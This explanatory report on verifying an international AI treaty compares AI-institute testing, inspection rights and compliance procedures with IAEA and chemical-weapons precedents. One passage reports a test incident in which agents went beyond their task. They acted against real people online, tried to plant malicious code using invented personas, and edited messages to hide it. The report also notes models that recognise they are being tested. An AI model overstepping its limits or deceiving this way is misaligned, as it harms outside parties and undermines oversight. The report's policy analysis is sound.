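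Singapore led the second exercise, in which members tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Human graders and an AI model both judged the answers. Their judgments sometimes differed, and the members concluded that people still had to check the AI model's grading. The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

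These exercises were useful practice for treaty work, especially the testing in several languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Telugu would be a problem for any treaty. But the members meant them to improve their methods, not to serve as proficiency tests. No institute received a grade or could lose its place by doing badly.

### What their guidance settles

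The members' first joint guidance, completed in July 2026, is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. Several of its rules could go almost unchanged into a handbook for designated laboratories. Testers should:

- write down what they want to measure before they begin;
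- run each task several times and report the uncertainty;
- keep full records of what the model received and produced, along with its version and settings;
- compare automated marks with human ones on a sample of answers;
- read the records for signs of cheating, or of a model remarking that it is being tested.

The guidance also tells testers not to tune their methods on the tasks they use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using a few tasks to explore, 70–80% to improve the prompts, and 20–30% for the final result. An institute with 100 tasks might use 3, 75 and 22. With only 22 final tasks, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way if the model's true success rate is 50%. A treaty body would need far more tasks, or a looser rule, before it could fairly keep a product off the market.

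Under the Network's guidance, testers should always mark answers in the same way but needn't always use the same prompts and tools. Treaty drafters would have to address this distinction. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a low score would then reveal little about what the second model can do. Fixed prompts make results easy to compare, but letting testers choose their own is better for finding a model's limits. Designated institutes should probably do a standard run, with the same prompts, tools and budget everywhere, and then an open run in which each institute tries its best to get the dangerous behaviour.

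Identical set-ups can also hide errors. The guidance recommends common testing software such as Inspect, from the British institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore. This prevents many of the errors that laboratories make when they write their own software, but if two laboratories use the same software and prompts, the same faults will affect both, and their results may agree but be wrong.

### What it leaves open

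The guidance doesn't cover most of the treaty's hard cases. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of whether a model is likely to misbehave. It refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents, although agents carry out the hacking tests that now cause the most concern. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, and a rule against releasing dangerous models can't work without a way to interpret them.

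The members also haven't settled whether a cheaper version of a test is good enough, or what an institute with little money should do first. Both questions matter if Kenya's results are to count as much as Britain's. According to the AI Security Institute, the French institute suggests starting from the decision a test is meant to inform, and running light tests first to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The AI Security Institute also noted that when the members met company representatives in San Diego in December 2025, they couldn't agree on how flexible a standard report form should be. A treaty body that had to compare reports from ten countries would want that settled early.

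The treaty body would also have to decide what to publish. Under the chemical treaty, an inspected state keeps part of the sample and can check the result itself, but a developer that received the test questions could train its next model on them. Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive questions and successful ways of getting past safeguards. A state might reasonably object to an accusation based on secret questions. The treaty body could let a neutral institute repeat the test and confirm the result without showing anyone else the questions.

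### What to do when two institutes disagree

Some disagreement is certain, even between honest and competent institutes. Take again the ban on any model that completes an attack in at least five of ten attempts, which a model with a true success rate of 60% escapes about 17% of the time. If two institutes test that model, the chance that one passes it and the other fails it is

2 × 0.17 × 0.83 ≈ 28%.

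If each institute made 100 attempts, with the limit at 50, the chance of a split would fall to about 3%. So the treaty body shouldn't treat the two results as votes. If both institutes used the same set-up, it should add their attempts together and apply the limit to the total.

If one institute counts two successes in ten attempts and another counts eight, their set-ups probably differ. Chance would produce a gap that large between two identical tests only about 1% of the time, even at a true success rate of 50%, where random variation is greatest. The company supplying the model may have served it differently to each institute, for example in a compressed form or with a shorter memory. One institute may also have used better prompts.

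The treaty should depart from the chemical model when two institutes get different results. A chemist who finds something that a colleague doesn't may have contaminated the sample. An AI tester who makes a model complete an attack has shown that the model can do it, so long as the records rule out cheating and the test was set up properly. The other institute's failure may only mean that it didn't find the right prompts. A sensible rule would have the second institute repeat the test with the first one's prompts and tools. If the attack works again, the higher result should stand.

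Whatever the rule, the disagreement should appear in the report. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors attach differing observations to their reports. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and other signatories similarly asked AI companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ.

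### Keeping the model in the laboratory

Just as a chemical laboratory has to prove that it can handle nerve agents without harming people nearby, an AI institute should have to prove that the model it is testing can't attack anyone outside. The British institute, the best-funded in the Network, learned the need for this from bad experience.

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents had gone beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. The institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

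In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. Another agent left messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

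The agents hadn't broken out of the test environment, because the institute had given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the test live.

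The institute later studied Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results, so an institute couldn't avoid the problem by refusing to test Mythos 5.

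A treaty body should inspect an institute's containment before approving the institute. The changes that the British institute has announced would make good first conditions: internet access only where staff can justify it, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and a check that agents can solve the task by the intended route. The body could add surprise drills in which a harmless program tries to get out, and measure how long staff take to notice.

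All approved institutes would need the same limits on internet access, because a model with fewer tools will probably score lower. They would also need a reason to report accidents. The British institute found the problem itself and published it within weeks. If it lost its designation for that, other institutes might not report their own accidents. It would be better to suspend an institute until it fixes the fault, as the chemical system does, and to withdraw designation only from institutes that hide what happened.

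### Where the comparison with chemistry fails

A chemical sample changes slowly and its contents don't depend on the chemist's method, whereas a model's score depends on the prompt, the tools, the budget and sometimes the company whose computers run it. Even with the same settings, a model may give different answers from one run to the next. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results show little about how a model behaves outside the exact settings of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford University told NPR that the uncertainty grows as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

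An AI certificate would have to be much narrower than a chemical one, in which two laboratories can report that a sample contains sarin. Two institutes testing a model could report only whether a specific version, with specified tools and a specified budget, completed specified tasks by a given date. Better prompts might change the result a month later, so the treaty body would have to decide how soon to test again.

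Unlike a liquid sample in a laboratory, a model may also recognize from clues in a question that it is being tested, and behave differently. Testers can look for remarks that reveal this awareness, but they don't yet have a good way to measure awareness that the model doesn't express.

Giving every laboratory the same thing to test should be easier with AI than with chemicals, because a model's parameters can be copied perfectly, whereas a chemical sample split eight ways yields small portions that may not be quite alike. But leading developers won't want to send the parameters, their most valuable secret, to institutes in eight countries. The institutes would more likely use the model over a connection to the developer's own computers, and would then need some proof that they had all tested the same model.

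Labelling models with codes would hide little about their origin either. A chemist can't tell from a vial which country it came from, but a tester can often recognise a model by its style or by asking it who made it. An institute would therefore usually know whether it was testing its own country's model or a rival's. The treaty body would have to rely more on its choice of institutes, and should probably make sure that at least one of the two has no national stake in the result.

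## The legal right to inspect: safeguards agreements and the Additional Protocol

A designated laboratory can test only what it receives, and a government won't send what it wants to hide, so inspectors need the right to go and look. IAEA inspectors get that right from the agency's Statute, a model safeguards agreement from the early 1970s, and a model Additional Protocol from 1997. Drafters of an AI treaty could reuse much of the wording, but they would have to change the provisions that work only because plutonium can't be copied.

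### Where an inspector's right comes from

Article XII of the IAEA's Statute gives the agency inspection rights only in its own projects and in arrangements where the states concerned have asked for safeguards. In those cases, inspectors "shall have access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the material under safeguards. A state that joins the IAEA without asking for a project or safeguards doesn't have to let inspectors in.

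The safeguards agreements that the non-proliferation treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons close this gap. (Brazil and Argentina have a joint one, which also involves their own inspection agency.) The agreements follow an IAEA model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or under its control elsewhere. The IAEA has the right and the duty to apply them.

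Nuclear inspection rests on consent, but a state gives that consent once, in advance, and it covers plants the state hasn't built yet. A state that later turns inspectors away breaks its agreement, whereas an AI company can withhold its next model from the British institute without breaching any obligation.

The model safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains in the non-proliferation treaty. An AI treaty should probably preserve inspectors' rights for a year or two after a state gives notice of withdrawal, since a state planning a forbidden training run has a good reason to withdraw before starting it.

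### From the declaration to the yearly conclusion

Safeguards start with a national accounting system, which each state runs itself. The state divides its nuclear facilities into "material balance areas", zones where it is possible to measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves and stays. It sends the IAEA a first report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, then reports changes monthly. Operators keep their records for at least five years. The state also gives the IAEA the design of each facility, so that the agency can choose the "strategic points" where it will take measurements and attach seals or cameras.

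Inspectors then compare the books with the material. For each zone the basic sum is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. The cause may be an imprecise scale, residue in the pipes or theft, so the IAEA has to state the limits of accuracy along with the figure.

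The model agreement sets the goal as "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but gives no numbers for either. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much plutonium within a month if it is separated, and within three months if it is still in spent fuel. These periods reflect how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Ten plants each missing 0.8 kg of plutonium, a tenth of a significant quantity, would together be missing enough for a bomb.

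The model agreement also limits routine inspections. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days a year, while the limit for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% is higher and never below 450. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities that year at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. For 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported over 14,000 days in the field at a similar number of places, an average of roughly 11 days at each.

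The inspectors' results are only part of the evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three kinds of information: what the state reports, what the IAEA collects itself, and everything else, including news, satellite images and tips from other states. About once a year, IAEA analysts compare the three and draw a conclusion about the country as a whole. If the conclusion is unfavorable, the matter goes to the Board of Governors. States have worried that this evaluation could quietly expand the agency's powers. The IAEA (2014) assured them that the evaluation created no new rights or obligations, and that checking nuclear material in the field would remain central.

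### Routine, ad hoc and special inspections

The model agreement provides for three kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Check the state's first report and later changes, or material crossing a border | Places where the first report, or a related visit, indicates nuclear material; shipping and unpacking points | One week; 24 hours for border transfers |
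| Routine | Check reports against records and material | The agreed strategic points | 24 hours for plants and stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%; one week elsewhere; some visits without notice |
| Special | Follow up a reported loss, or information that the IAEA considers inadequate | Additional places, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consulting the state |

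On a routine visit, inspectors can read the records, measure the material, obtain samples and check the instruments. They may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, and the state may send officials along with them.

The IAEA can seek a special inspection if it suspects a hidden site, but the process is slow. It must consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access, and any dispute can go to three arbitrators. The Board can avoid that delay by deciding that access is essential and urgent and calling on the state to provide it. But the Board can't force the state to comply, and North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.

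### Why Iraq's hidden programme led to a second agreement

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material it had declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council found a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Weighing the declared material more carefully would not have revealed this programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre the IAEA had been visiting all along, but in buildings its inspectors could not routinely enter.

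According to the IAEA, the cases of Iraq and then North Korea led it to strengthen the safeguards system. It could take some measures under its existing agreements. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2018), a think tank that argues for a hard line on Iran, notes that the IAEA's governing bodies affirmed in a series of decisions in the early 1990s that the agency had to verify undeclared as well as declared nuclear material. That duty was hard to fulfil without more information and access, which required new legal authority. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace the talks that followed in an IAEA committee in 1996 and 1997. The Board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

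States took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol as a remedy, and each then had to accept it separately, which some still haven't done. An AI treaty that let inspectors enter only declared data centres would have the weakness that Iraq exploited, and there might not be six years to correct it. The treaty should include wider inspection rights from the start, even if they make the negotiations harder.

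### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires a much longer declaration. Within 180 days the state must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, the manufacture of certain specialised equipment, its plans for the next ten years, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. It updates most of this by 15 May each year. It also reports exports of specialised equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm them. If a state buys such equipment for a hidden plant, the exporting government's report can reveal the purchase.

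The Protocol also creates "complementary access", which lets inspectors look for undeclared activities or settle a question about the declaration. They must give at least 24 hours' written notice and say why they are coming. If they are already at a nuclear site for another inspection, they need to give only two hours' notice, and sometimes less, to visit any other building there. That rule would have covered the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

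The right is weaker away from nuclear sites. Inspectors can ask to take environmental samples at any location, but a state that is "unable to provide such access" may offer a neighbouring location or some other means. The state also normally gets a chance to explain before the IAEA asks to visit. The terms of the chemical weapons treaty are much stricter. Wasil and colleagues describe its challenge inspections, which any member can request against another at 12 hours' notice and which the accused state can't refuse. Yet no member used this right in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a wrong accusation would embarrass the accuser and invite one in return. A treaty body that can ask for access itself, as the IAEA can, doesn't have to wait for a government to take that risk.

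A state can also refuse a particular inspector. Under the 1972 model, the IAEA proposes a named official, and the state has 30 days to accept or reject that person. The Protocol instead treats a state as having accepted if it doesn't object within three months. Under either text, the state can withdraw its acceptance later, and it doesn't have to give a reason for refusing. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Board considers the matter. The right to refuse inspectors would cause more trouble in AI, because relatively few people can tell what a large computing cluster is doing, and many of them have worked for one of the companies they would inspect.

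Managed access lets a state protect its secrets during a visit. The state might cover equipment, switch off screens or keep inspectors to an agreed route. It can do this for safety, to protect commercial information, or to avoid spreading knowledge that would help others build a bomb. But inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on at the site.

The older agreement has two similar provisions that would suit data centres well. A state can keep sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. It can also ask for a special balance area around a secret industrial process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without seeing the process itself.

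Even with all these rights, the IAEA may need years to become confident about a country. A state with a Protocol can earn the "broader conclusion", a finding that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Among states with a Protocol, a comprehensive agreement and an inspection plan tailored to them, 71 had the broader conclusion in June 2023 and 37 did not, according to Hiroshima for Peace. A legal right to inspect also doesn't guarantee access. In June 2026, the IAEA's director general said that an interim peace accord gave his inspectors access to Iran, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Tehran had just indicated that key sites would stay off-limits until a final deal.

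### The exceptions for nuclear powers

Much of this system doesn't bind the states that matter most for AI. The non-proliferation treaty doesn't require recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, to accept safeguards. According to a report by the U.S. Congress, the United States had no obligation to sign an Additional Protocol. It did so partly to encourage others. Its version contains a "National Security Exclusion", which lets American agencies withhold information and access, as the State Department explained in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) adds that the United States also decides for itself when managed access applies.

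If the United States and China copied these terms into an AI treaty, either could unilaterally exclude a military data centre from inspection. The IAEA could accept such an exclusion because everybody already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, and inspections there were never meant to show that it had none. The main question in an AI treaty is whether the two leading powers are keeping the limit.

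The standard agreement for other states has a military gap too. It covers peaceful activities, and a state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor. The state must tell the IAEA how much material is involved but needn't reveal anything classified. An AI treaty could similarly require armed forces to declare how many chips they have and let inspectors count them and measure their power use, without requiring them to show what the chips compute. Inspectors might then be able to rule out a very large training run without learning anything else about the site.

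### Clauses for the example treaty

A first draft for the example treaty could look like this:

1. Within 180 days, each party declares every data centre on its territory that holds 1,000 or more advanced AI chips. It gives the owner, the main users, the number of chips and the links to other data centres. It also declares computing that its companies or armed forces control abroad.
2. Each party requires operators to keep an inventory of their chips and a log of large computing jobs for five years. It reports changes within 30 days of the end of each month.
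3. At least 60 days before a training run above 10^27 FLOP begins, the party tells the treaty body where it will take place, on how many chips and for how long.
4. Inspectors may enter a declared data centre on 24 hours' notice to count chips, install and read instruments, and re-run samples of the declared work. They may make one visit in four without notice.
5. Inspectors may enter any other building on the same site on two hours' notice. They may enter any other location on 24 hours' notice if they state in writing what question they want to settle. The party may propose another way to settle it, but if that fails within seven days, it must let them in.
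6. At least 30 days before a developer releases a model trained above the limit, it lets two designated institutes run the model, with its safeguards on and off.
7. A party may reject an inspector within 30 days, but it must always have at least 20 accepted inspectors, from at least ten countries.
8. Inspectors may not copy or remove a model's parameters, its training data or its source code. The party may hide these from view if inspectors can still count the chips and check the declared work.
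9. Each year the treaty body tells the party and the treaty's council what it has concluded, and how sure it is.

The numbers are open to argument, but some of them follow from the treaty's limit. At the speeds assumed earlier (10^15 operations a second, 40% of which do useful work), the number of chips that could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year is

10^27 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 79,000.

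In the example treaty, the closest equivalent to 8 kg of plutonium is 79,000 chips. If that many are missing from a state's accounts, the state could have a forbidden run under way and finish it within a year. To keep each site below the 1,000-chip threshold, it would need about 80 sites working together for that year.

The figure will shrink as chips improve, to about 40,000 if they become twice as fast. The Protocol deals with technical change by letting the IAEA's Board update its technical lists on the advice of experts. The changes take effect four months later without new ratification. An AI treaty should put its chip definitions and thresholds in an annex that can be updated the same way.

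Giving 24 hours' notice does little harm to a count of chips, because nobody can move 79,000 chips, in nearly 10,000 servers of eight chips each, out of a data centre overnight. But even two hours' notice would be far too long to detect a training run in progress, because an operator can stop the run in seconds and delete the logs in minutes. The fourth clause therefore lets inspectors leave instruments behind, and the treaty would depend on those instruments much more than the IAEA depends on its cameras.

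The sixth clause departs from nuclear practice because inspectors cannot test a model without running it, whereas IAEA inspectors may not operate the plant they inspect. The clause also applies only to models trained above the limit, although a smaller model could still be dangerous. A wider clause would cover thousands of harmless products, so the drafters would need another way to select the models worth testing.

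### What does not carry over

Chips are physical objects, so a treaty body could account for them much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. If a data centre starts with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000, it should have 115,000. Computation is harder to account for, because neither an idle hour nor an hour spent on a forbidden run leaves anything that an inspector can weigh. Inspectors may still find uranium particles years after a plant has closed, but a finished training run leaves a model and some records on storage devices that the operator can hide or destroy.

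Models are also harder to account for than nuclear material because they can be copied. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store is 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory will show no loss. A seal on the storage device can show that nobody has opened it since the inspectors left, but not whether someone copied the model beforehand. The IAEA can end safeguards on material that a reactor has used up, whereas a treaty body could never be sure that a state had deleted the last copy of a banned model. The treaty therefore has its best chance of stopping a banned model before or during its training.

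Copying also creates a loophole in the example treaty, because a state could follow both rules and still obtain a forbidden model by stealing one or receiving one from an ally. Nuclear agreements require both the exporter and the importer to report transfers. That works for heavy cargo crossing a border, but not for a file. The treaty would probably need a separate duty to protect the parameters of the largest models from theft, with inspections of the security measures.

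Private ownership does not rule out inspection, since the IAEA already inspects many nuclear plants run by private companies. But those companies usually need a licence to handle nuclear material, and they have kept accounts of it for decades. A cloud data centre may need only planning permission and a power connection, and it may serve hundreds of customers who have nothing to do with the treaty and expect their data to stay private. Inspectors would normally use managed access at such sites.

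Concerns about protecting companies' secrets can keep a right to inspect from being established. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposed way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The treaty still has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party to the treaty, and the world learned of the program from defectors.

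### Where the nuclear tools have a match

Krawec went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each, both for model development and for computing power. Krawec discusses three in detail and rates how feasible each would be now.

The highest rating goes to a database of public information. The IAEA's version gathers news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates how relevant it is. Analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags. An AI version could follow model releases, patents and chip shipments. Nobody would have to give permission, and Krawec suggests that independent researchers could build it. The Network's members could also build it, which would give them some practice in looking for what a country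 hasn't declared.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States already send the IAEA some trade data that no agreement requires. AI companies similarly publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec would like companies to add incidents, results of attacks on their safeguards and summaries of the computing power they used. Such reporting depends on companies' goodwill, as does the institutes' testing.

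The third tool is a list of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips to cooling systems, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that plants submit. Krawec rates it low because it needs a central authority that can demand the list and keep it confidential, but an AI treaty would create that authority. The ratings measure what people could do without a treaty, so tools that need more legal power score lower. They are a sensible guide to what the Network should try first, but the hardware list is the tool the example treaty can't do without.

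### National law for private data centres

A treaty binds governments, so inspecting a company's data centre also requires a national law that obliges the company to let inspectors in. Chemical weapons inspectors depend on such laws too, and many countries have been slow to pass them. The OPCW (2025) counted 118 states whose laws fully covered inspectors' access and 12 whose laws partly covered it. It counted no such law in the other 63 of its 193 member states, 28 years after the treaty took effect. More states (127) had full rules to protect confidential information.

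Gaps like these would matter less for AI if they were in countries with no large data centres. The treaty could require the few countries that have most of the chips to have a working law before their ratification counts. That law would need to make companies declare their chips, keep logs, admit inspectors and let institutes run their models. It should also set penalties and let a judge issue a warrant quickly when a company refuses, because a million-chip data centre could complete a forbidden run during a month-long court case.

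The United States already has rules of this kind for nuclear inspections. The law implementing its Additional Protocol, as published by CounselStack, allows inspectors to enter only after the US government has given the site's owner or operator written notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 784* sets out the procedure, including for visits to places not listed in the US declaration, if the government agrees to them. The bureau and CAISI are both part of the Commerce Department, which could therefore supply both the officials who escort inspectors and the specialists who understand the models, though Congress would have to give it new powers over data centres.

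National institutes could also collect and audit declarations from data centres, a job that has little to do with testing. Under the 1972 model, the IAEA makes full use of the state's own accounting system and checks its findings independently. A state can expect fewer routine inspections if its system is reliable and run by people independent of the plant operators. An institute that audited declarations well could reduce inspections of its country in the same way. It would need auditors and engineers as well as people who test models. It also could not check its own country's accounts for the treaty body, since it would have prepared them.

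Among the Network's members, the European Union has the clearest power to compel a test. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and require access through the developer's online interface or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

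This is close to what the example treaty needs for its release rule. The Commission could order the access and designated institutes could run the tests. But the Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, and a company could avoid it by keeping its models off that market. It also exempts systems used only for military purposes, and gives nobody the right to search for an undeclared data centre.

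Europe has a stronger precedent in its nuclear law. Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) lets the Commission send inspectors into member states, with access at all times to places, data and people. The IAEA's Statute has almost the same wording, but here no further agreement is needed. The Commission has to consult a state only before an inspector's first assignment there. EU governments accepted this from an institution they had built together, with courts to restrain it. The United States and China would be giving such rights to a new organisation whose staff might include each other's nationals, so they would probably insist on something closer to the Additional Protocol, with its notice periods, escorts and right to reject inspectors.

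## Who decides that a state has broken the treaty, and what follows

Inspectors with access to data centres will eventually find something odd, such as a site that used far more electricity last month than its declared work can explain. They can report that fact, but declaring that the state has broken the treaty and punishing it are separate acts. Existing treaties assign these three acts to different people, which protects states from hasty accusations but slows the process.

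### Officials report, governments judge

At the IAEA, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The inspectors and the Director General are international officials, while the Board's 35 members represent governments. The Board needs only a simple majority of those voting to find that a state hasn't complied. It must then tell the state to correct the violation and report it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

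The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that each of these steps is formally compulsory. In practice the Board has a lot of freedom, because the IAEA's Statute sets no deadline for reporting to the Security Council and, according to another Arms Control Association article, doesn't define non-compliance. The nuclear test ban gives governments an even larger role, since it leaves them to judge the data themselves.

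The IAEA's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either. The United States and China are both permanent members, so if an AI treaty copied this arrangement, the two states whose compliance matters most could each block such action against itself.

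The OPCW divides the work in a similar way, but in Syria its staff did more than report facts about chemicals. The Fact-Finding Mission established whether chemical weapons had been used. In 2018 the member states created the Investigation and Identification Team to establish who had used them, and in 2020 it concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out chemical attacks in 2017. The team isn't a court, so the member states still had to decide what to do. They suspended Syria's rights in the organisation in April 2021, while Russia's vetoes protected Syria at the Security Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

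An AI treaty body would need a team like this. A company in one country might rent chips under a false name from a cloud data centre in another and use them for a forbidden job. Instruments might detect the job without identifying the company or showing whether either government knew.

### North Korea: a false declaration and a refused inspection

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and inspectors began work in May. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, but by July inspectors had found that the plutonium and the waste didn't match each other or the fuel's declared history.

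*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes the months of argument that followed. Inspectors took more samples, requested operating records and asked to see two sites suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea allowed brief visits in September. One site turned out to have nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other, the visitors saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control, but later information suggested that it had another level below ground.

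North Korea wouldn't let the inspectors back in. It objected that the site was military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. The IAEA answered that it couldn't ignore the information, because its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration. An AI inspectorate would often face the same objection, because much of the evidence on hidden data centres would come from intelligence agencies. It should try to get some evidence of its own before relying on theirs.

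On 9 February 1993 the Director General requested a special inspection of that building and another suspected waste site nearby. The Board called the access essential and urgent, and gave North Korea a month. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the non-proliferation treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against, according to The Independent, and Pakistan was among those that abstained.

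The Board found that North Korea had refused access it owed, and that the IAEA therefore couldn't verify that no material had gone into weapons. It did not find that North Korea had hidden any plutonium. Nobody could seriously dispute the refusal, whereas experts could have argued about the plutonium for years. The example treaty should allow the same two findings, so that its council could act against a state that locks out inspectors without having to prove what happened inside.

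The consequences were weak. The Security Council passed a resolution in May but imposed no sanctions. WISE International reported that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. North Korea still didn't open the two sites. In February 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Board that North Korea had been in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993, according to a transcript from the Acronym Institute. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

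### Syria: a building that no longer existed

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert, and Syria cleared the site. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused further visits. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared. Despite opposition from Russia and China, the IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance that June and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

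VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the IAEA's history. But an AI treaty body could easily face a case like Syria's, in which the evidence was gone by the time inspectors arrived. The IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance on a judgement of "very likely". An AI body would have to decide how sure it must be before it accuses a state of a training run whose model and logs no longer exist.

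### Iran: fifteen months from finding to referral

The procedure worked for a while with Iran. An opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and, when it didn't, passed a series of sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept to the deal at first, but it then gradually stopped complying.

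A separate dispute concerned uranium particles at places that Iran had never declared. Inspectors wanted Iran to explain the particles credibly, say where the material and equipment were now, and let them take samples. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance in a resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), but put off reporting the finding to the Security Council. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, according to DW. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in later that month.

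Iran then suspended cooperation. It agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but cancelled the agreement after another critical Board resolution in November 2025 (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding. The referral imposed no new sanctions, and Russia and China could veto any that followed (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

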